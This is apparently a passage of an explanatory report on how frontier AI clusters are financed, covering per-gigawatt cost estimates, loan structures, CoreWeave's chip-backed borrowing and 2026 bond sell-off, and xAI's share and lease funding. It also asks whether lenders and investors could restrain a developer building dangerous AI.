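# Financing an owned frontier AI cluster, and whether lenders and investors can act as a restraint

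## What a frontier AI cluster costs and how outside money pays for it

A frontier AI cluster is a set of AI chips large enough to train or run the most capable AI models of its time, together with the building and power supply that serve it. One cluster now costs tens of billions of dollars. Few AI developers have that much money, so most rent time on machines bought by a hyperscaler (one of the few very large cloud and technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) or a neocloud (a younger company whose main business is renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave).

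A cloud company that rents computing capacity to an AI developer can close the developer's account, raise the price when the contract ends, or keep the capacity for its own products. It could also cut off a developer that was building something dangerous. It can't do this to a developer that runs its own cluster, but that developer still has to pay for the cluster. If the money comes from outside, the people who supply it may be able to refuse. How much they can restrain the developer depends on the cluster's cost and on the financing contracts.

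Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and building permits, lists the owner and the user of each large site separately, and the two often differ. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns Stargate Abilene in Texas, which OpenAI uses. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 1, which its competitor Anthropic uses. Meta, by contrast, both owns and uses its Prometheus site.

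"Owning" a cluster can mean several things. A company may hold title to the land, building and chips and owe nothing on them. More commonly, it holds title but has pledged the property to lenders. In a third arrangement, a financing company buys the chips and leases them to the developer for most of their useful life, while another company owns the building. The developer doesn't legally own the leased chips, but it runs them, and the leasing company has no control over their operation. A cloud operator can stop a customer's work remotely, whereas a leasing company generally has to wait for a missed payment or other breach of contract and then repossess the equipment.

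### The price of a gigawatt

The usual measure of a cluster's size is the electrical power its equipment can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt would supply about a million American homes. Published costs per gigawatt differ partly because they count different power. Epoch AI separates four nested measures: the AI chips alone, the servers that hold them, all the computing equipment including the switches between servers (IT power), and the whole facility with its cooling, lighting and electrical losses. A building that draws 1 GW in total has well under 1 GW of servers, so it costs less per gigawatt of facility power than per gigawatt of server power.

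Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a typical cost of $44 billion per GW of server power. Of this, $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to land, the building, electrical and cooling equipment, and construction labor. By December 2026 the figure in Epoch AI's *Methodology* was $38 billion per GW of IT power. The difference probably comes from the change of unit rather than a fall in price, since Epoch AI takes IT power to be 1.14 times server power, and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion. On either basis, a gigawatt of total facility power costs about $30 billion.

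Epoch AI's researchers apply the same cost per watt to every site, whatever chips it holds, because they find that chip cost per watt has hardly changed over time. A more recent estimate for current chips, made in October 2026 by analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein, puts a 1 GW data center at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chip. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported the estimate in *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation is the most expensive option, and Jalapeno, which OpenAI designed for its own use, is among the cheaper ones.

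Four months earlier, in June, Bernstein had estimated that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity would cost $47.3 billion. The journalist 卜 set out the calculation in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. One rack of 72 chips draws 220 kilowatts, and racks take about 78% of a site's power, so a gigawatt of facility power supports 3,557 racks. At $9.1 million each they cost $32.3 billion, and the physical infrastructure adds about $15 billion. In October Bernstein cut its estimate to $7.52 million per rack, mainly because it revised its assumptions about memory prices and storage capacity. With the same number of racks, that change lowers the total by $5.6 billion. The full estimate fell by $7.8 billion, so other inputs must have changed too. A 16% drop in four months suggests that all of these estimates are uncertain.

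In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates the cost of a 200-megawatt (MW) campus. The building costs $11 million per MW, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add $0.4 billion. Computing equipment adds $5.6 billion, assuming that AI chips take up 70% of the capacity at $40 million per MW. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. This is close to Epoch AI's $44 billion partly by chance, because Van Nieuwerburgh uses a higher price for equipment but fills only part of the site with it. If AI chips took up all the capacity, the same prices would give $53 billion per gigawatt.

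| Estimate | Power counted | Cost per GW | Computing equipment | Building, power and land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Servers | $44 billion | $30 billion | $14 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, March 2026 | Campus capacity, 70% of it for AI chips | $41 billion | $28 billion | $13 billion |
| Bernstein, June 2026, in 卜 | Whole facility | $47.3 billion | $32.3 billion | $15 billion |
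| Bernstein, October 2026, in 金融界 | Probably whole facility, as in June | $34.6–39.5 billion | – | – |
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | All IT equipment | $38 billion | $26 billion | $12 billion |

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has put the cost as high as $50 billion per GW, according to partner content on The Information's site. A reasonable rough estimate is $40 billion per GW, plus or minus 25%. Estimates vary less in how they divide the cost than in the total, and computing equipment makes up 68% in every estimate that gives a breakdown.

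Chips and memory make up most of the cost of that equipment. In the June calculation that 卜 described, the 72 main processors in a rack cost $55,000 each, or $3.96 million together. Memory and storage cost about $3.2 million, and networking costs $1.27 million. Much of the processor price is profit for Nvidia. Stacy Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst behind these figures, estimated that for the previous chip generation, the same capital would buy nearly 19% more racks if they used custom chips sold at margins of around 50%, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Suppliers that earn this much on each sale have a strong reason to help their customers borrow.

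The largest site in operation is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceXAI owns. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,246 MW, so at $38 billion per GW it would cost about $47 billion. About 80% of such power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the cost could plausibly be anywhere from $34 billion to $66 billion. The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that it will reach 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028, which would cost about $86 billion at the same cost per GW. A year earlier, Epoch AI expected Fairwater to cost over $100 billion and be complete by September 2027.

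According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Both rates are faster than the longer-run trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), where the power needs of the leading systems doubled every 13 months and their hardware cost doubled every year. If cost per watt stays flat, doubling power every ten months multiplies the cost of the largest site by 2.3 each year. After a year of that growth from Colossus 2, the largest site would cost about $109 billion. No site that Epoch AI tracks will cost that much even when complete, so either growth will slow or developers will spread their spending across several sites.

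A developer that has paid for the largest cluster in the world therefore does not stay independent of financiers for long. To keep its position, it needs a larger sum within a year or so, and it must raise that sum early because construction is slow. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, going from first construction to 1 GW of facility power took between one and 3.6 years.

### From a capital sum to a yearly bill

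Equipment that wears out has a yearly cost. The standard way to find it is to treat the purchase price as a loan that the owner pays off in equal annual installments:

payment = capital × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the annual interest rate and n is the number of years over which the owner repays. If the owner uses its own money, r is the return that money could have earned elsewhere. Economists call the part after the multiplication sign the capital recovery factor, which is the share of the original sum due each year.

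Epoch AI applies the formula in a model of a typical data center with 1 GW of IT power that a US hyperscaler owns and operates. The servers are Nvidia's GB200 systems, from the generation before Vera Rubin. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, most of it for capital. Servers and networks cost $26 billion up front, which a capital recovery factor of 0.24 converts to $6.2 billion a year. Construction costs $12 billion up front, or $1.6 billion a year at a factor of 0.13, which is lower because the building lasts longer. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and average use of 71%. Bernstein's analysts assume a much higher electricity price, 15 cents, and get $1.3 billion a year for power, compared with $7.9 billion for depreciation.

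The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful. Epoch AI finds that it rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nobody has run current-generation chips for seven years, so anyone who lends against them has to guess how long they will stay useful.

The interest rate matters much less. Suppose a developer borrows $30 billion for equipment and repays it in equal installments over five years. At 6% interest, it pays $7.1 billion a year. Doubling the rate to 12% raises the annual payment by only about 17%, to $8.3 billion, because the loan is so short that most of what the developer pays is principal. Total interest over the five years rises from $5.6 billion to $11.6 billion, but the developer must repay the $30 billion at either rate. Cutting the repayment period from five years to three, with the rate still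 at 6%, raises the annual payment by 58%.

On a building loan repaid over 20 years, going from 6% to 12% interest raises the annual payment by 54%, so high rates can restrain spending on long-lived assets more than spending on chips. But a weak borrower may be unable to absorb even the 17% increase on a chip loan. Lenders watch the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. With a 17% increase, a developer with a ratio of 1.2 at 6% would fall to 1.03 at 12%, and one that started at 1.1 could not cover its payments in full.

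A developer with healthy revenue, however, can cope with a disapproving lender that charges more much more easily than with one that refuses, because a refusal leaves a gap of billions that somebody else has to fill at once. A partial boycott therefore has limited effect. If half the market refuses and the other half doubles its interest rate, the developer's yearly payments on its chips rise by about a sixth and it still builds the cluster. To stop it, nearly everyone able to lend on this scale has to refuse.

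### How outside money reaches a cluster

Equity is money paid in return for a share of ownership, with no promise of repayment. Investors lose their stake if the company fails and share in the gains if it does well. Equity suits spending with an uncertain payoff, such as training a model that may not sell. It also dilutes the existing owners' share. If they sell a fifth of the company, they give up a fifth of all later profits and usually some of the votes.

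A lender expects its money back with interest, and will accept a lower return than a shareholder if it has good protection. One protection is collateral, property that the lender may seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. Another is a covenant, a promise in the loan contract, such as to keep a minimum amount of cash or to take on no more debt. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender gains rights even if every payment has arrived on time.

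Buildings and power connections are familiar collateral, but chips are harder to lend against. Van Nieuwerburgh compares lending against chips with aircraft leasing, where a long-lived machine earns predictable income, but judges the comparison imperfect. Chips have a shorter economic life, and their value depends on how AI models evolve and how much computing people want. People who run neoclouds think lenders worry too much about this. At the panel reported by The Information, Nick Robbins of CoreWeave argued that old Nvidia chips such as the V100 and A100 still earn strong returns well past their expected lifespan. Robbins sees the rental prices, but he also has an interest in the claim because he works in corporate development at a company that borrows against such chips.

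The lenders are banks, buyers of public bonds and, increasingly, investment funds and insurers, whose loans are known as private credit. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that hyperscalers' additional computing needs will require $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, more than half of it from outside capital. About 60% of the total would be equity and 40% debt. Private credit would supply some $800 billion of the debt, ordinary corporate borrowing $200 billion and securitized structures $150 billion. As of mid-2026, even the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations.

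The sums are large by historical standards too. US data center capacity could grow by as much as 200 GW between 2026 and 2032, from about 50 GW now. Van Nieuwerburgh applies the 200 MW campus's cost per megawatt to this growth and gets $8.2 trillion, or roughly 2.8% of US output a year, compared with an average of about 2.4% for railroad investment between 1865 and 1890. The 200 GW figure is better read as the top of the range because it rests on announced plans, many of which may never be built.

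Lenders often lend to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to own the deal's assets and owe its debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one called AI XPV Platform, which borrows from investors, buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments service the debt. Because the SPV holds the lease, the racks and the debt, each party can see what it is owed and what it can claim. The arrangement also isolates the risk, because lenders normally have a claim on the SPV's property and contracts but no general claim on the developer that uses the machines. They have no say over the models the developer trains or over its other clusters.

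An AI developer renting a building wants a short lease because it does not know what equipment it will need in five years, but the building's lender wants lease payments to last as long as the debt. One way to satisfy both is a residual value guarantee, in which the tenant promises to pay the owner if the leased asset is worth less than an agreed floor when the lease ends. The tenant can then leave early, and the lender still gets most of its money.

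The tenant's promise is only as reliable as its finances. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026 that many firms driving the demand for frontier AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had no public credit rating and could not support large-scale infrastructure financing on their own. They got their computing through hyperscalers and in effect paid to use those companies' creditworthiness. Another way to supply the missing creditworthiness is a backstop, a third party's promise to cover a lender's losses if the borrower or tenant stops paying. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when Anthropic deploys more of these chips, makes this promise in the AI XPV deal. It does not provide the money at the start and may never have to pay anything.

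The same deal indicates how much a backstop can lower the interest rate. Its debt is split into tranches, which differ in interest rate and order of repayment. The largest tranche, $24 billion, is backed by Broadcom and pays 5.75%. The $4.5 billion junior tranche has no such backing, is repaid last, and pays 8.5%. Epoch AI points out that the gap of 2.75 percentage points reflects both the backing and the order of repayment, so it is an upper bound on the price of the backstop alone. Under the annual-cost formula, that gap changes the yearly payment by less than 8% over a five-year term. The backstop probably helps the developer more by increasing the amount of money available. Many insurers and pension funds won't hold debt that depends on a young company, whatever interest it pays, unless an established company backs it.

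A company that guarantees the debt therefore has a veto of its own. Investors lent Anthropic $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, so some would still have lent if Broadcom had declined, but they probably would not have lent $34.5 billion.

### Five moments of refusal

A financier can say no at five points in a deal: the first commitment, each staged payment, a covenant breach, refinancing, and default. Its freedom to refuse and the damage a refusal does vary greatly across these points.

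Before the first commitment, a financier can refuse for any reason, including a fear of what the developer is building. Nothing exists yet, so a refusal prevents the cluster altogether if the developer can't raise the money elsewhere, though it may well be able to. This is the only one of the five moments that an ordinary shareholder gets. Once investors have paid for their shares, they have no installment to withhold and no debt to call in, and they can refuse again only when the company next sells shares. They may have votes in the meantime, which give them some influence if the founders do not hold a majority.

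Many large loans are paid out in stages. Under a delayed-draw loan, the lender commits the whole sum at the start and releases each part once the borrower meets agreed conditions. Epoch AI reports that lenders in the AI XPV financing expect to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as racks arrive, an average of about $2.2 billion per stage. Staging keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment that lenders could seize. It also gives lenders repeated chances to stop, but a lender that withholds a payment when the borrower has met every condition breaches the contract. If lenders do stop halfway through, the developer still has half a cluster it can use, because data centers come into service in stages.

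A covenant breach lets the lender act before the borrower misses a payment. The lender can waive the breach for a fee, demand a higher interest rate, refuse to advance more money or call in the whole loan. Covenants are meant to protect repayment, so they are triggered by financial trouble such as too little cash, too much debt or the loss of a large customer. A developer whose model was dangerous but sold very well would not breach them. Lenders could in principle add safety conditions to a loan, and a breach of those would give them the same options.

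Refinancing means replacing a debt that falls due with a new one, so lenders can again decide whether to lend. How often a developer needs to refinance depends on how the loan is repaid. A developer that repays $30 billion in equal installments over five years at 6% owes only $13.1 billion after the third year and nothing after the fifth, so it never has to refinance those chips. A bond that pays only interest leaves the full $30 billion due at maturity. Few developers could pay that from cash, so lenders who had changed their minds by then would have real power over the company, though they could also lose a good deal by pushing it into default.

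A lender's most drastic rights come with a default, but that is also when it has the least freedom to use them. It can seize the collateral, but computing equipment loses value quickly and a half-empty data center earns little, so lenders often do better by renegotiating with the existing tenant. Some deals also have a guarantor. If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased racks, Epoch AI explains, Broadcom, as guarantor, could take over the lease or arrange a sale, and would then cover remaining losses on the senior debt up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The developer could lose its machines either way, but they would stay in use, because a creditor that wants its money back sells or leases them to the highest bidder, most likely another AI developer.

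## CoreWeave: loans secured on AI chips

CoreWeave has paid for most of its growth by borrowing against its AI chips and its contracts with the customers who rent them. It ran about 70 MW of data centers at the end of 2023 and more than 850 MW two years later. Its earnings could not have paid for that expansion. According to CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, it lost $1.2 billion on revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025, and its debt rose from $8.0 billion to $21.6 billion.

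CoreWeave rents clusters to AI developers and does not build frontier models itself. But it has to publish the terms of its loans, which most private developers do not disclose, and a developer borrowing to buy its own chips would approach many of the same lenders.

### From customer contract to loan

CoreWeave's process starts when a customer signs a take-or-pay contract, according to the prospectus for its first public share sale (CoreWeave, 2025). The customer reserves a set amount of capacity, typically for two to five years, and pays a fixed price per chip-hour whether or not it uses the chips. It usually pays part of the price in advance, on average between 15% and 25% of the contract's total value. CoreWeave orders the equipment at about the same time, so that it doesn't buy chips that nobody has reserved. It pays its suppliers on delivery, spends about three months installing the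 machines, and only then starts billing the customer monthly. The loan covers the gap between paying for the chips and collecting the rent on them.

CoreWeave borrows this money through subsidiaries. For a $3.1 billion loan in May 2026, the borrower was CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC (DDTL stands for delayed-draw term loan). Its lenders have a claim on substantially all of its assets, including the chips and the income from customer contracts. They also hold a pledge of all the shares in the subsidiary.

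The subsidiary draws the money in stages. Under the May loan, it could draw until September, with a fee of 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026). The chip-backed loans cover only part of the purchase price, and the share they cover depends on the servers' depreciable cost. CoreWeave has to fund the rest, partly from customers' advance payments.

Once the machines are running, the subsidiary services the debt from customers' payments. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for the May loan defines "Available Cash" as what customers pay under their contracts, plus receipts from interest-rate hedges. It excludes new loans and money from shareholders. Loans of this type normally let the borrower pay running costs such as electricity first, because the machines bring in no revenue unless those are paid, then interest and principal, with the remainder going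 to the parent. The subsidiary must also keep a cash reserve in a separate account, and covenants restrict the dividends it can pay.

### What lenders have charged

CoreWeave took out its first large chip-backed loan in July 2023, which let it borrow up to $2.3 billion. The effective interest rate is 15% including fees, and CoreWeave must repay the loan in quarterly installments by March 2028. It still owed $1.6 billion at the end of 2025.

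The second loan, in May 2024, was much larger and cheaper, with an effective rate of 10%. The investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar led the loan, which CoreWeave announced as $7.5 billion and lists in its annual report as up to $7.6 billion. According to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, by the finance professor Schmedders (2026), the other lenders included funds run by Carlyle and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ. Repayment began in January 2026, and the final payment on each part of the loan is due five years after CoreWeave received that part.

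Both loans have covenants that restrict further borrowing, dividends, investments, asset sales and mergers, and that require CoreWeave to hold some cash in reserve. CoreWeave must repay early if it defaults or if control of the company changes hands. The parent company guarantees both loans in full, so the lenders can pursue it if a subsidiary's chips and contracts don't bring in enough.

More recent loans have interest rates that float above SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight.

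| Loan | Maximum amount | Interest rate | Customers behind the loan | Parent's guarantee | Minimum debt service coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 15% effective | – | Full | – |
| May 2024 | $7.6 billion | 10% effective | – | Full | – |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25% | Meta | Specified misconduct only | 1.15 |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.50% | Two large customers without investment-grade ratings | Full | 1.35 |
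| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.50% | A mixed group, with shorter contracts | Full | 1.35 |

All these loans finance AI servers, and the March 2026 loan is the best evidence that their price depends on who the customer is. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back the loan. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that the lenders gave up most of the parent's guarantee, which now covers only specified "bad acts". They also accepted a smaller cash cushion, yet charged half the margin of the May loan, which relied on a different customer.

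At a coverage ratio of 1.35, the subsidiary's cash could fall by 26% and it could still pay its debts, but any fall below 1.35 is a breach. On the March loan, the equivalent fall is 13%. These tests start only when the drawing period ends, because until then some of the chips are not yet earning.

The number of possible lenders has grown as well. Thirteen banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Deutsche Bank and Sumitomo Mitsui, helped arrange the May 2026 loan. Investors offered more money than CoreWeave wanted to borrow, and the margin fell by half a percentage point from the first discussions. A lender with qualms about AI could then have dropped out without affecting the deal, except perhaps by raising the rate slightly.

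### Chips as collateral

A lender to a chip owner has to consider what the chips would sell for if the owner's customer stopped paying. Suppose lenders advance $80 against servers that cost $100, and the borrower repays in five equal yearly installments at 10% interest. After two years, it still owes $52. If the servers lose 30% of their value each year, they are then worth $49, and selling them would almost cover the debt. If they lose 40% a year, they are worth $36, and selling them would leave nearly a third of the debt unpaid.

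CoreWeave argues that old chips keep earning money. In its 2025 prospectus, it reported moving older A100 chips to new contracts, with the same or new customers, and keeping them in heavy use. Nick Robbins made the same case for CoreWeave on the panel reported by The Information, where Charles Fisher of Lambda, another neocloud, disputed the usual assumption that chips depreciate over six years. Neither company gave a price. An operator can keep an old chip busy by cutting its hourly rate, so a lender cannot infer from heavy use how much the next contract will bring in.

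Lenders have mostly avoided the question by getting their money back while the first contract is still running. In earlier loans, the contracts lasted at least as long as the debt. But CoreWeave (2026) announced that the August 2026 loan runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three, a gap of 24 months. The company presented the change as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips.

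If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal yearly installments at 10% interest, it would still owe about $1.2 billion of the $2.6 billion after three years, when the average contract ends. To pay that off, it would have to renew the contracts or find new customers for three-year-old chips. The actual repayment schedule may be faster, which would leave less debt at that point.

The lenders charged for this risk. The August margin was a full percentage point above the May margin, although the guarantee and the coverage ratio were the same. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) gives the loan's credit ratings as Ba2 from Moody's and BB+ from Fitch, both below investment grade. The August loan has a broader group of customers, which should have made it cheaper, so the extra point may understate what lenders wanted for the two uncovered years. But AI borrowing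 in general was getting harder by late summer, which may explain some of the increase.

The parent company has a longer mismatch, between its building leases and its customer contracts. It rents most of its buildings, and at the end of 2025 its operating leases had an average of 11 years left, while its customer contracts averaged about five years. It owed $13.6 billion in future rent on leases already in effect and $38.5 billion on leases that had yet to start. A further lease on a 393 MW site will cost $13.5 billion to $14.4 billion over 16 years. Chip lenders can hope to be repaid before the chips are obsolete, but the parent will still owe rent on the buildings and have to buy new chips to fill them.

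### Microsoft and Nvidia

Loans backed by contracts depend on the customers who signed them. Schmedders points out that about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 came from Microsoft. In early 2025, CoreWeave expected Microsoft's share of its future contracted revenue to fall below half once it counted a new OpenAI contract worth up to $11.55 billion. Both figures can be right because a contract takes years to turn into revenue.

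Microsoft can't freely exit a take-or-pay contract, but it can decline to renew. That decision probably affects CoreWeave's size more than any one lender's view does. CoreWeave's borrowing costs also depend on its big customers, as the Meta loan shows.

Nvidia offers some protection against a customer leaving. In September 2025 it agreed to buy, until 2032, computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to its own customers. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* puts the order's initial value at $6.3 billion. Nvidia also invested $2 billion in CoreWeave shares in January 2026.

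Under the promise, Nvidia would pay CoreWeave for computing time, so lenders would benefit indirectly. The order's initial value was less than a fifth of the $35.6 billion that CoreWeave owed in June 2026. The protection would be weakest if demand for AI computing fell everywhere, which is the event lenders fear most, because Nvidia's own sales would fall when CoreWeave had the most unsold capacity.

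The manufacturers of CoreWeave's servers and other hardware profit from each sale and also lend to the company directly. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave owed $3.8 billion under this financing, mostly for terms of one to three years.

### The bond sell-off of October 2026

CoreWeave also borrows without collateral. Holders of its unsecured bonds have a claim on the parent company, but the chip lenders have first claim on the pledged chips. The parent sold one such bond in April 2026, which pays 9.75% a year and matures in October 2031, and another in June, which pays 9.625% and matures in 2032.

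Investors began to sell in mid-October. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer would earn at the current price, so it rises as the price falls. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), drawing on Reuters, put the yield on the June bonds at about 15% in the week ending October 16, up from 9.675% at issue. At a 15% yield, the bonds would trade at roughly 80 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave's shares fell by about a quarter in the same week.

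Bond investors were pricing in a better than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations, according to a New York Times report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One simple way to estimate such a chance is to divide the bonds' extra yield over safe government debt by the share of their money that investors expect to lose in a default. For example, if the extra yield is 11 percentage points and investors expect to lose 60% of their money, the implied chance of default is about 18% a year, or a little over 60% over five years.

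That figure comes from a market price, and it probably overstates the risk of default investors saw. Buyers of risky bonds want to be paid for bearing the risk as well as for their average losses, and the formula counts both as probability of default. The result also depends on the assumed loss in a default. But a yield that high still closes off a source of money. If CoreWeave had sold new unsecured bonds that week, it would have paid about 50% more interest than in June.

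Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, called the market's moves irrational. The shares recovered somewhat after Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the company. Some investors compared CoreWeave with WeWork, the office company that took long leases and rented out desks for short periods. CoreWeave rejects the comparison. It has a fair point, since many of its customers have signed contracts lasting years and must pay regardless of use, but its own leases run much longer than those contracts.

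The bonds had not recovered by early November. On November 6, CNBC reported that the yield on the 2032 bond had passed 16% (cited in Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*). Five days later, CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast and ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). One analyst still called the company "a structurally challenged business".

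Its results support both views. Third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, and customers had signed contracts worth a further $132.5 billion. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) gives the quarter's net interest cost as $846 million, or 23% of revenue. The company plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026, nearly three times the revenue it expects for the year. It also has old debt to replace, and the researcher Lockwood calculates that about $7.5 billion of what it owed at the end of June falls due within a year.

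CoreWeave can still borrow against chips and contracts, and its customers are starting to finance it too by paying in advance. These prepayments came to $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and the company expects another $9 billion, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Bond investors who feared for their money therefore closed off only one source of funding, at least for a while. They didn't stop the company from building for customers who had already signed, and bond investors with a different worry probably wouldn't have either.

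### After a default

The events of default listed in the filing on the May 2026 loan include missed payments, breaches of covenant, bankruptcy, a change of control, default on certain other debts, and "certain adverse events" affecting important contracts. Under that last item, lenders may be able to act as soon as a major customer contract is in trouble, even if the subsidiary has made every payment on time. None of the listed events concerns the models that customers train.

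Lenders could then demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. In the first three years, the borrower would also owe a premium, which is 2% of the principal in the second year. The lenders could call on the parent's guarantee and claim the subsidiary's cash. As a last resort, they could take the collateral.

Because the subsidiary's shares are pledged, lenders can take ownership of the subsidiary or sell it with its chips and contracts in place. The customer would then owe its monthly payments to a company with a new owner. This would be much less disruptive than removing the chips, which would need another building with power and cooling. The new owner would still need an agreement with the landlord and someone to operate the machines, so CoreWeave might well keep running them under contract.

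So a default doesn't necessarily interrupt anyone's training run. Lenders that owned the chips could in principle switch them off, but they would lose the rent and might face a claim from the customer.

This kind of debt can also discourage a cloud company from restraining its customers. Suppose CoreWeave wanted to cut off a customer that it believed was training a dangerous model. If that customer's contract secured a loan, the subsidiary that borrowed the money would lose the cash it uses to repay its lenders, and the lenders might be able to declare a default. In the March 2026 loan, a single contract supports up to $8.5 billion of debt. CoreWeave could try to lease the capacity to someone else, but the refusal would be very expensive until it did.

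### A developer with no contract to pledge

A developer that buys a cluster for its own use has no outside customer whose payments it can pledge. It could copy the form of a CoreWeave loan by setting up a subsidiary that owns the chips and rents them to the developer, but the value of that rental contract to lenders would depend entirely on the developer's own ability to pay. The developer's income from AI products may be large, but subscribers can usually cancel within a month and few business customers commit for five years.

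Lenders accept less creditworthy customers in return for a higher interest rate. The May 2026 loan relies on two customers without investment-grade ratings, and its interest margin is 2.25 percentage points higher than that of the loan that relies on Meta. Over a five-year term, that difference adds only about 6% to the yearly payments. But the lenders also had CoreWeave's full guarantee, so they could pursue CoreWeave if a customer failed. A developer borrowing for its own cluster would have to offer a substitute for that guarantee, such as a supplier's guarantee or a large contribution from its shareholders.

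An independent developer would also face more questions before getting a loan. A lender to CoreWeave can look mainly at Meta's or Microsoft's credit, but a lender to an independent developer has to judge the whole business, including whether the next model will sell and whether governments will let the developer operate. That lender could treat safety as a commercial risk.

A developer could borrow on terms closer to CoreWeave's by renting part of its cluster to a company with a strong credit rating and pledging that contract as collateral. It would have to give up the use of those chips for the length of the contract, which could be most of the useful life of current chips.

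## xAI's Colossus: share sales, corporate bonds and leased chips

CoreWeave borrows against contracts with customers such as Meta. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had no such contracts to pledge when it began building Colossus, its cluster in Memphis. xAI is the clearest case of a frontier developer that built its own site instead of relying on a cloud company, and it was making heavy losses at the time. In February 2026 it merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which therefore disclosed much of xAI's financing when it sold shares that June.

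According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for that sale, the AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Much of the revenue came from advertising and subscriptions on X (formerly Twitter), which had merged with xAI. The business lost $1.2 billion even before depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring costs. On its own, it had no cash from operations to pay lenders, and its debt service coverage ratio would have been below zero.

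| When | Source of money | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | xAI preferred shares, Series A to C | $13.8 billion | No repayment |
| 2025 | xAI preferred shares, Series D and E | $19.9 billion, including $2.0 billion from SpaceX | No repayment |
| June 2025 | xAI notes and loans | $5 billion | Mostly 12.5% |
| November 2025 to early 2026 | Three chip leases from Valor | Probably about $16 billion of equipment | $20.2 billion of lease payments |
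| March 2026 | SpaceX bridge loan | $20 billion | SOFR + 0.75% to 1.75% |
| June 2026 | SpaceX public share sale | $86 billion | No repayment |
| Mid-2026 | SpaceX bonds | $25 billion | Up to 6.65% |
| October to November 2026 | SpaceX chip lease from an Apollo entity | $44 billion | Up to 8.75% |

The bridge loan, the public share sale and the bonds financed SpaceX as a whole, not only its clusters.

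### Shareholders paid first

Investors in xAI's preferred shares paid for most of the first stage of Colossus. Preferred shareholders get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up, but they have no right to repayment otherwise. xAI had borrowed very little by the end of 2024. The combined accounts of SpaceX, xAI and X showed $12.6 billion of debt at that date, nearly all of it from Musk's purchase of Twitter.

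The price new investors paid per share rose from $11.97 in Series B to $21.65 in Series C, $36.56 in Series D and $75.46 in Series E. By the end of 2025, xAI had raised $13.5 billion from Series E with fewer than a third as many shares as it had issued for $7 billion in Series B. With demand this strong, a few investors could refuse to buy for any reason with little effect on xAI's fundraising.

Later investors in xAI had little say in how it was run. Each Series A share cost $1 and carried ten votes, while each share in the later series carried one vote. At the end of 2025, Series A shares accounted for about 2% of the money invested by preferred shareholders and 87% of their votes. Later investors who disliked the company's decisions could decline to buy more shares, but they could not outvote the Series A holders.

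Musk's SpaceX bought about $2 billion of Series D shares, nearly a third of the round, and in January 2026 Tesla, which he also runs, committed to invest. Outside investors still supplied most of the money, though some may have invested as much because of Musk as because of xAI.

### Borrowing at 12.5%

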